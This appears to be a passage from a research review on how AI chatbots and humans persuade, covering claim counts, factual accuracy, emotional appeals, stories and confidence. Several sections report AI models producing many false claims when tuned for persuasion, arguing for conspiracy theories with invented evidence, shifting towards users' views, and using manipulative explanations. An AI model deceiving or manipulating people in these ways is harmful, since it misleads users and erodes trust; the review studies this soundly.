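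The number of claims leaves much of the persuasive effect unexplained. The reward model, for example, added 1.15 claims per conversation with the Llama models and made them 2.3 points more persuasive. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of that gain. The reward model presumably also picked better arguments or better wording.

Differences in the amount of information may also explain why studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single message. In *Levers*, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their model made similar core arguments in both formats. The messages in *Levers* were only 200 words long, which left much less room for facts than a nine-minute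 conversation.

Newer models seem to use still more facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the persuasion prompt and 60 of the positions from *Levers* with a newer model, and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in *Levers*. Nobody has compared the models directly, so the reason for the increase is uncertain.

### AI against human experts

If information is what persuades people, AI should have an advantage over humans, who can't recall and type dozens of facts in a few minutes. Early comparisons found no such advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a standardised difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans of 0.02, which is practically zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that conversations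 with its AI changed opinions 65% as much as conversations with people.

The results in the meta-analysis varied much more than chance would predict, so there are large differences behind the average. The search for studies also ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 estimates came from messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were weaker models, and these messages were under 200 words, which left little room for extra facts.

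*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave humans a much better chance. In its first three experiments, British participants discussed one of ten policies by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers told the models to use facts and evidence. Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, while others were the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 such workers, or professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. There were also 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

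The table shows how far each group shifted attitudes compared with an active control group.

| Human persuaders | Effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. These effects were immediate, and most of them faded within months. In a fourth experiment, the AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

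To help the debaters catch up with the AI, the researchers brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its prompt, learn how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's attitude, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they were 1.0 point more persuasive, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

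The debaters learned to use more information. They made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But this implies they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5, while the AI made about 37.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a new condition, the AI wrote about 55 words per reply and took about 92 seconds. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

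The slower AI exchanged about as many messages as before, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop. People's ratings of the AI fell most on the questions about information, by about 12 points out of 100 for both how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much.

### How much does the link between claims and persuasion prove?

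Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations from the first two experiments, four with human persuaders and nine with AI. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. On this scale, each doubling of claims goes with the same increase in effect, so the tenth claim adds more than the thirtieth.

Thirteen points are few, but the fit is too close to be due to chance. If the groups are independent, a 95% interval for the true figure is roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The fit among the human groups alone is also 0.89, but that uses only four points, and chance would produce a fit at least that close nearly 6% of the time.

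The bigger difficulty is that the groups with more claims also differed in other ways, such as mostly sending longer messages and sending them faster. When the researchers considered the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. But a correlation between group averages can't rule out every other difference as an explanation.

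The experiment with the slowed AI is better evidence of causation, because participants were randomly assigned to the slower version. However, the restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies at the same time. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each short message has more time to think of objections than someone who receives 294 words at once. To isolate the effect of the claims, researchers would have to keep length and timing the same and replace some of the claims with general remarks.

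The number of claims doesn't fully explain the debaters' results either. After coaching, they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, although they made fewer than 5 claims per conversation and it made about 12. In an analysis of all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval runs from −0.1 to 3.0. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. Information is probably still the main reason for the AI's lead, but the number of claims is only a rough measure of it.

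### Why would more claims persuade better?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims could be more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. Having more claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. Or the listener may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

Suppose a chatbot is defending the traffic charge to Ben, and only an argument about his daughter's asthma could win him over. A chatbot that makes 37 claims will probably mention air pollution, and one that makes 12 may not. If each claim has a 10% chance of persuading him (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37, so the shorter conversation would have about 73% of the effect of the longer one. If every claim instead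 added the same amount, the shorter conversation would have only 12/37 of the effect, or 32%.

The slowed AI had about 70% of the full effect. This counts against the idea that each claim adds the same amount, but it doesn't prove that a single suitable claim changes a person's attitude. That explanation fits less well if the chance of a claim being suitable isn't 10%, and the curve would look much the same if each claim added a little less than the one before.

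In *Just the Facts*, the AI made about 18 claims per conversation when its replies were short, compared with 26 in the standard version. *Levers* found a gain of 0.3 points per claim, so the short version should have been about 2.6 points less effective. Instead, it reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard version, and the interval around that estimate makes it unlikely that shortening the replies weakened the effect by more than about 1.5 points. This fits the idea that a few relevant claims produce most of the effect. But the believers had already told the AI why they believed the theory, so it could address those reasons from the start. People discussing a policy may give it less to respond to.

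The small benefit of personalisation suggests that finding the right argument for each person isn't the main difficulty. Some of the models in *Levers* were given each participant's reasons for their initial opinion, which should have helped them find that argument, but the gain was only 0.4 points. Perhaps the models used this information badly, or the conversation gave the other models enough information.

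A better experiment would vary which claims people see. A chatbot could first find out what matters most to each person about the issue. It would then give one group three claims about that concern, a second group the same three plus twenty claims about other aspects of the issue, and a third group the same three plus twenty restatements of them.

If one suitable claim is enough, all three groups should change their minds about equally. If each distinct claim adds something, only the new claims should increase that change. If people treat the number of claims as a cue, restatements should increase it too, though Petty and Cacioppo would expect this mainly when elaboration is low.

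### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a separate AI system with web search rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

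The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. Such a chatbot would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

The false claims may not be what made these models persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of ones it knows well and start making false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions is more informative, and it found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number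 of claims.

People seem to be poor at noticing false claims, though. In the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

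Arguments for conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth has an advantage, since a fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories studied false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) expands the same team's earlier account of GPT-4o without safeguards. The model raised belief when arguing for the theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them. Yet about 27% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of its claims against them. Ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, argued for the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

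Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but did not noticeably weaken its arguments against them. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%. When it still argued for a theory, it had 64% of its usual effect on belief. In the other conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

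We would expect this if information persuades people. There are plenty of facts to use against a false theory and fewer to use for it, so a rule against false claims hinders the theory's defenders more than its critics. Defenders can still persuade people by selecting facts that favor the theory.

In a further experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

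| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even though it was instructed to argue for it, so belief fell. The other three models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against one. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude and was less persuasive, but three models are too few to support a general rule.

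A model's instructions and training strongly affect the accuracy of its arguments, but telling it to be truthful doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary on the election experiments quoted in Nature Asia (2025).

People can learn to distrust an unreliable AI if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with an AI adviser that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong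 persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

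## How do emotions persuade, and do chatbots persuade through them?

Much of chatbots' persuasive power seems to come from the information they provide, but they can also write a frightening warning or a touching story. Advertisers and health campaigners have long used fear and humour to persuade people. Whether emotional appeals make chatbots much more persuasive than facts alone depends partly on how emotions change attitudes, which psychologists have mostly studied without AI.

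### Five effects of one frightening leaflet

Suppose the leaflet about the traffic charge shows a child struggling to breathe and warns that exhaust fumes cause asthma attacks. It frightens Ben, whose daughter has asthma. *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015) applies the elaboration likelihood model to emotions and distinguishes five ways his fear could affect his attitude to the charge.

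If Ben barely reads the leaflet, his fear can act as a cue. Fear is unpleasant, and someone who isn't thinking much may attach an unpleasant feeling to whatever is in front of him. Ben then likes the charge a little less, even though the leaflet supports it.

If he reads carefully, he can treat his fear as an argument for the charge. He may decide it is a good one, because the danger is real and the charge would reduce it. Petty and Briñol describe a 1997 experiment in which sad people rated a sad story more highly than happy people did, apparently because they took their sadness as evidence that the story worked.

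Fear can also bias careful readers' thoughts without their noticing. Once Ben is afraid, he can more easily picture his daughter in hospital, so the warning seems more likely to come true. In a 1994 experiment by Wegener, Petty and Klein, people who enjoy thinking were more receptive to arguments about the benefits of following advice when they were happy, but less receptive to arguments about the harms of ignoring it. Happy people thought the benefits were more likely and the harms less likely. People who suspect such a bias sometimes correct for it.

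If Ben hasn't decided how closely to read the leaflet, his fear may determine it. One theory is that unpleasant feelings signal a problem, which makes people look more closely. This would make the leaflet more persuasive if its arguments were strong and less persuasive if they were weak. Most of the evidence comes from comparing happy people with sad people, and happy people usually scrutinise messages less. But they read uplifting messages at least as carefully as sad people do, and experiments on anger have had conflicting results.

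Finally, suppose the photograph is on the back, so that Ben becomes afraid only after he has thought about the arguments. People tend to feel uncertain when they are afraid, so he may trust those thoughts less, whether they favoured the charge or not. Briñol and colleagues (2007) had students read strong or weak arguments for compulsory identity cards on campus, then recall a happy or a sad event. The strong arguments persuaded happy students more than sad students, and the weak arguments persuaded them less, because happy students were more confident in what they had just thought.

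The same fear could make Ben support the charge more or less, which again raises the worry that the model can explain anything. Researchers can test its predictions by controlling how much people think and when the emotion arises, but attitudes alone may not show which process occurred. In a 1993 experiment by Petty and three colleagues, people saw an advertisement for a pen during either a funny or a neutral television programme. Some expected to choose a free pen afterwards, and others expected to choose coffee. The funny programme improved both groups' attitudes to the pen, but only those expecting a pen also had more favourable thoughts about it. This suggests that the mood biased their thinking and acted as a cue for the others.

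### When does frightening people work?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. It usually describes how bad the danger is (severity) and how likely it is to affect the audience (susceptibility). It may also reassure people that the recommended action works (response efficacy) or that they are able to do it (self-efficacy), a distinction made in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022). A leaflet could tell Ben that leaving his car at home would reduce the fumes near his daughter's school (response efficacy) and that the bus stops outside his door (self-efficacy).

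The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, explains why reassurance might matter. People first judge the threat, and if it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger by following the advice. Otherwise they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. On this account, frightening people who feel helpless is useless or even harmful.

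*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and other theories in a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none. The average standardised effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35). On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 24, that would be about 7 points. The table shows the main features that went with larger effects.

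| Feature | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance about efficacy of either kind | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Advice to do something once, such as get vaccinated, and not repeatedly | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Emphasis on both severity and susceptibility, compared with neither | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Fear appeals also worked better in samples with more women. The effect rose by about 0.03 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women, which implies a difference of about 0.3 between an all-male and an all-female sample. These comparisons are between studies that may have differed in other ways, so they don't prove that adding a feature to a message would make it more effective.

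The results support the milder half of Witte's theory. Messages with reassurance had larger effects, but those without it still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. However, about 85% of the variation between the samples' results reflected more than chance, so some messages may well have backfired in particular groups. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made no clear difference (−0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24), but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

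*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) is closer to Witte's original view. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (0.31) but had no effect when it was low. These criteria allow a better test of the theory, but only six studies met them.

The two findings may be compatible, because a message without reassurance doesn't necessarily leave people feeling helpless. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting would help. To separate missing reassurance from discouragement, Bigsby and Albarracín coded 158 comparisons with 19,736 people for each kind of efficacy information. Fear appeals influenced intentions and behaviour more when they presented the recommended action as effective. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference,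 and neither did telling them it was ineffective. This counts against the common claim that a fear appeal needs both kinds of reassurance, though people who are told they are capable may not believe it.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from fear itself. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. In those, the fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation, but they usually also gave people more information about the danger. Ben might support the traffic charge because the leaflet frightened him or because he learned that fumes cause asthma attacks, and most of these experiments can't separate the two.

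Messages that make people feel bad about themselves may be riskier. Ma, Mo and Gal (2021), in *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, asked American students whether they had ever downloaded pirated music or software, and nearly all admitted to some piracy. Their agreement with statements against piracy was then 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.2 among students who hadn't had to answer. Writing about a sunny Saturday after seeing the anti-piracy message raised agreement to 5.5. The better mood may have made the students more open to the message, or just more agreeable in their answers.

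### Stories

Stories also rouse emotions, but the main theory of how they persuade involves more than emotion. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes people as "transported" when their attention, feelings and mental images all focus on a story's events. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Someone absorbed in a story about a girl with asthma has little attention left for objections to a traffic charge. They may also adopt her point of view or remember a similar experience.

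*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of experiments that used films, television and radio programmes. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.15 to 0.40), nearly the same as the average for fear appeals. Across all outcomes, the effect was 0.32 in laboratories, where people have little else to do but watch, but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the interval included zero.

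Printed stories also seem to persuade people. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found an average correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and agreement with the attitudes it expressed, and the size of the effect did not depend on the medium.

Stories outperform no message more easily than they outperform a good factual message. When Rahmani and colleagues compared stories with other messages containing equivalent information, the estimated advantage for attitudes was 0.44, but the interval, from −0.54 to 1.43, was too wide to show whether stories worked better. Any advantage may depend on the outcome measured. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis of environmental messages, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act,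 while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on circumstances such as local framing.

A story's length may also affect how well it persuades. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, finds inconclusive evidence that stories help correct false beliefs. It notes that the experiments that found no effect used short messages like those on social media, which may not have given people time to become absorbed. Chatbot replies are often short as well.

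### Emotional rewriting by AI

To isolate the effect of emotional wording, researchers need versions of an argument that differ only in emotional tone, and an LLM can produce these in large numbers. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 short arguments that each contained a logical fallacy. One concluded that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. Four LLMs then produced 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story or a vivid image, or by replacing neutral words with loaded ones. In the ferret example, a model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching the animals play.

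Three people judged each argument. They chose which of five fallacies it contained, if any, named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. Emotional rewriting made the fallacies harder to identify. The readers' score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell from 0.56 to 0.48. Readers still thought 86% of the rewritten arguments contained some fallacy, compared with 91% of the originals.

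Yet the rewritten arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Stories and loaded words lowered the detection score by about the same amount, but stories made the arguments slightly more convincing and loaded words slightly less. Evidently, people can miss the flaw in an argument and still not be convinced by it.

Both results need some caution. In an earlier check on a larger set of models and techniques, the rewriting had preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of cases. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable models and techniques, but some of the remaining arguments may still be mislabeled. The effect on convincingness may be small partly because the arguments were so bad, since 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone's attitude changed.

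The rewriting often failed to produce the emotion, with readers reporting none at all for nearly half of the arguments. When they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, they found the argument about 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than average. Readers detected fallacies poorly when they felt fear or sadness and well when they felt enjoyment. But Chen and colleagues couldn't randomly assign what people felt, so the emotions may not have caused these differences. For example, someone who already believes a warning is more likely to be frightened by it.

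The results were broadly similar in an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which GPT-4o explained its predictions in neutral or persuasive language. The explanations led the 320 participants to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't make them more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. The extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, but the experiment didn't test emotion alone.

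### Do chatbots do better with facts or feelings?

In most direct comparisons, facts persuade better than emotional appeals. Marusich and colleagues cite Simchon and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) as evidence that when models are prompted to write emotional messages, these persuade less than logical, unemotional ones. In the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were also more persuasive when prompted to use facts and evidence than when prompted to use sympathetic deep canvassing.

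The conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* show roughly how well a chatbot persuades without facts. The version without evidence, which used stories and appeals to empathy instead, reduced belief by only 2 or 3 points more than chats about an unrelated topic did. The standard version reduced it by nearly 10 points more. The comparison is approximate because the unrelated chats were part of a separate experiment with a different model.

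In three experiments, ChatGPT's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as human-written stories from earlier research did, and generally provoked fewer objections (Chu and Liu, 2024, *Can AI tell good stories?*). But Chu told the University of Florida that AI is still worse than people at writing engaging stories (*People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*). Readers also disliked stories they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually wrote them.

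The voice that tells a story may matter more than the text. In *AI vs. Human Voices*, Dai, Lee and Kim (2024) had 228 people listen to a human or an AI voice correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines, with or without a story. The human voice changed attitudes more, and its advantage was especially large with a story. People also found the human more credible, but this didn't explain why the story increased the advantage. Synthetic voices have improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed.

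In ordinary conversation, users tell stories too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Both were most likely to change position when participants described their own experiences. Perhaps these stories gave the chatbot something personal to respond to, or perhaps people tell them when they are already reconsidering. Because the chatbot gave way so easily, the study is a poor test of how persuasive a chatbot that held its position could be.

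### Does a warm manner change beliefs?

People may like a warm, understanding chatbot without believing anything new, so measuring how much they like it doesn't show whether it persuaded them. *Just the Facts* measured belief itself and found that a chatbot instructed only to inform changed beliefs as much as the standard version, despite building much less rapport at the start.

That comparison is imprecise, however. The smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect implies a standard error of a little over 2 points, if "reliably" means the usual 80% of the time. The warmer manner could then have added up to about 4 points or taken away up to about 5. The instruction to inform may also have changed other things besides the warmth.

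Motivational interviews were often the least effective treatment Argyle and colleagues tested, which is another hint that a sympathetic approach isn't enough. But GPT-4 was supposed to add no arguments of its own in these interviews, so the results don't show what sympathy adds to a good argument.

### A weak route or a poor test?

Older research only partly supports the objection that a few minutes of text are a bad way to arouse emotion and that chatbots would do better with pictures, voices or more time. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.36 in text and 0.20 with pictures or videos, but the difference could be due to chance. Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media for stories either. Text can clearly carry an emotional message, and most experiments on fear appeals measured the result on the same day.

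A better objection is that chatbots' emotional messages may not have aroused much emotion. The fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues studied raised fear by about one standard deviation and shifted attitudes and behaviour by about 0.3 standard deviations. If an emotional prompt raised fear by only a quarter as much, and the effect on attitudes shrank in proportion, attitudes would shift by about 0.07 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 24, that is less than 2 points, too little for many chatbot experiments to detect. Health warnings also concern the reader's own body, while many political experiments concern policies that will hardly affect the participants.

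Facts and emotions are also hard to separate. A chatbot that tells Ben how many local children went to hospital with asthma last year makes a checkable claim, but it may also frighten him. Researchers who count claims but don't ask about feelings will credit the whole effect to information. If they asked people what they felt during the conversation, as Chen and colleagues did with written arguments, they could at least tell whether an emotional prompt had worked as intended.

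Today's chatbots probably can't change attitudes to policies and conspiracy theories much by using emotional language without good evidence. The short experiments are enough to show that this persuades less than facts do, but they are much less informative about the effect of warmth. Trust in a friend usually takes months to develop, so a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show how much someone would believe a chatbot they had confided in every evening for a year.

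## How does confidence strengthen or weaken persuasion?

People may believe a trusted friend partly because the friend sounds sure. The listener's own confidence can also help or hinder persuasion. Suppose Ben opposes the traffic charge and reads the leaflet that supports it. Psychologists use "attitude certainty" for how sure he is of his opposition and "thought confidence" for how sure he is of the thoughts he has while reading. The leaflet's author may also sound certain or admit that the evidence is mixed.

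### Certainty about an existing attitude

Attitude certainty is different from extremity, so Ben can be completely certain that the charge is a slightly bad idea. Attitudes held with certainty resist attack and predict behaviour better. Chaiken's theory suggests one reason, since someone who is already as sure as they want to be has little motive to think again.

*Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) divides certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that it is right. Earlier research it cites found that repeatedly stating an opinion makes it feel clearer, while learning that other people share it mainly makes it feel more correct.

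In their own experiment, 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then falsely told some of them that their thoughts were strongly based on their values. These students rated the clarity of their attitudes at 6.4 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.6 among students who received no feedback. The attitudes themselves did not differ significantly. Certainty can therefore rise without the attitude changing, and researchers who measure only attitudes will miss this. The researchers conclude that values affect clarity but not correctness. This is doubtful, because students' ratings of how correct their attitudes were also rose by 0.65 points, nearly as much as their ratings of clarity.

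People can also become more certain of an attitude by resisting an argument against it. In experiments published in 2002, psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that this happened only when people believed the argument was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. The extra certainty made their attitudes more resistant to later arguments and better predictors of what they intended to do. In later experiments, certainty rose only when the argument came from an expert, and mainly when people had thought hard about it.

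This happens because people draw conclusions from their own resistance. If Ben can answer a transport professor's best arguments, he has some reason to think his view is sound, but answering a feeble leaflet gives him little reason to think so. A failed attempt to persuade him may therefore make him harder to persuade next time, even if his rating of the charge hasn't changed.

However, certainty may not always protect an attitude. According to *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), certainty amplifies the attitude's main effect. Suppose Ben thinks the charge is unfair but good for his daughter's asthma. If this mixed attitude mainly makes him waver, being certain that he is torn could make him easier to persuade.

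### Confidence in one's own thoughts

According to Petty, Briñol and Tormala's self-validation hypothesis, people's thoughts about a message affect their attitudes only if they trust those thoughts. On this view, confidence in one's thoughts increases persuasion when the thoughts favor the message and reduces it when they oppose the message.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of Ben's thoughts would move his support for the charge by 4 points out of 100 if he trusted it completely. The change in his attitude is then

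4 × (favourable thoughts − unfavourable thoughts) × confidence,

where confidence runs from 0 to 1.

| Ben's thoughts about the leaflet | Change if his confidence is 0.25 | Change if his confidence is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 favourable, 1 unfavourable | +3 | +9 |
| 1 favourable, 4 unfavourable | −3 | −9 |

Greater confidence makes a good leaflet more persuasive and a bad one more counterproductive. If a researcher averaged the results for the two leaflets, confidence would seem to have no effect.

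Petty, Briñol and Tormala tested this in four experiments published in 2002. *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* (Schweiger and Cress, 2019) describes the third. Students read strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam and wrote down their thoughts. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, they recalled occasions when they had felt either confident or doubtful about their thinking. Students who recalled feeling confident trusted their thoughts about the exam more, and their attitudes followed those thoughts more closely. This is good evidence for self-validation because remembering the occasions could not have changed what the students had already written.

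Briñol argues in *Embodied Persuasion*, published in In-Mind, that people's own movements can also affect how much they trust their thoughts. In experiments that Briñol and Petty published in 2003, students nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message through headphones, supposedly to test the headphones. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less persuasive. An agreeable mood could explain the first effect but not the second. Nodding may have made students more confident in their own thoughts, including their objections to the weak arguments. But because they nodded while listening, it could instead have made them pay closer attention to the message, which could produce the same pattern. The students' attitudes alone therefore can't show that confidence was the cause.

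The original team replicated the main finding with advertisements. In the two studies in *Self‐Validation of Cognitive Responses to Advertisements* (Briñol, Petty and Tormala, 2004), confidence in positive thoughts made an advertisement more effective and confidence in negative thoughts made it less effective, regardless of the type of product.

Schweiger and Cress, who were not part of that team, used the same method of raising confidence to study how people choose and judge what they read. They asked people for arguments for and against psychotherapy and antidepressants, had them recall feeling confident or doubtful, and then let them browse blog posts about both treatments. Confident people chose more posts that fitted their existing views and rated those posts more favourably. Doubtful people showed no such preference when choosing posts, and rated the opposing ones more favourably.

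This supports the idea that confidence strengthens whatever thoughts people already have, and suggests another reason why attitudes held with certainty last. It is only a partial replication, however, because the thoughts came before the persuasive material rather than in response to it. Schweiger and Cress also cite a meta-analysis in which confidence tended to reduce people's preference for information that agrees with their views, perhaps because confident people feel less threatened by opposing views. The effect of confidence may depend on whether it makes people feel that they are right or makes them feel less threatened.

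### Does asking people how sure they are change their answers?

Researchers usually measure certainty by asking people how certain they are, but asking may itself affect people's opinions. *Rating our certainty* (Double, Pinkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 200 people each. Participants answered a series of questions on a scale from −10 to +10, and about half also rated their confidence after every answer.

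The table shows how far answers typically were from the midpoint, calculated as the square root of the average squared answer.

| Task | With confidence ratings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you like this painting? | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| How much do you agree with this general statement about life? | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| When was this painting made? (1500 to 2000) | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Asking people to rate their confidence made their opinions more extreme and their factual estimates less extreme. The average answer did not shift, so opinions became more polarised, moving closer to the ends of the scale. Double and colleagues suggest that people who have to state their confidence look for reasons to stand by their first reaction. When a question has a right answer, the same request may remind them that they could be wrong.

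The differences are small, and all three were barely statistically significant, with p-values between 0.039 and 0.046. A larger replication could easily find weaker effects. Nobody tried to persuade the participants, so the experiments don't show that asking about certainty makes people harder to persuade. But they are a reason for researchers to ask the control group the same certainty questions as the persuaded group.

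### Speakers who sound sure

Listeners often assume that a person who sounds confident is probably right. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and it is sensible when people are more confident about things they know more about. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* tested it with 56 students working in pairs. On each of 23 trials, the researchers gave the partners strong or weak evidence, and each student's pay depended on both partners' decisions. Partners with better evidence tended to be more confident and more persuasive. However, the students had no reason to mislead each other, whereas a salesman can sound confident regardless of what he knows.

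In conversation, much of the impression of confidence comes from the voice. Confident people speak faster and louder, at a lower pitch and with falling intonation, according to a review by Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*. In experiments they describe, digitally lowering a speaker's pitch made the speaker seem more confident and the message more persuasive. They argue that a confident voice, like an emotion, can affect persuasion in several ways, including by changing how much listeners trust their own thoughts. If listeners think about the arguments and find them weak, a confident speaker could therefore persuade them less than a hesitant one would.

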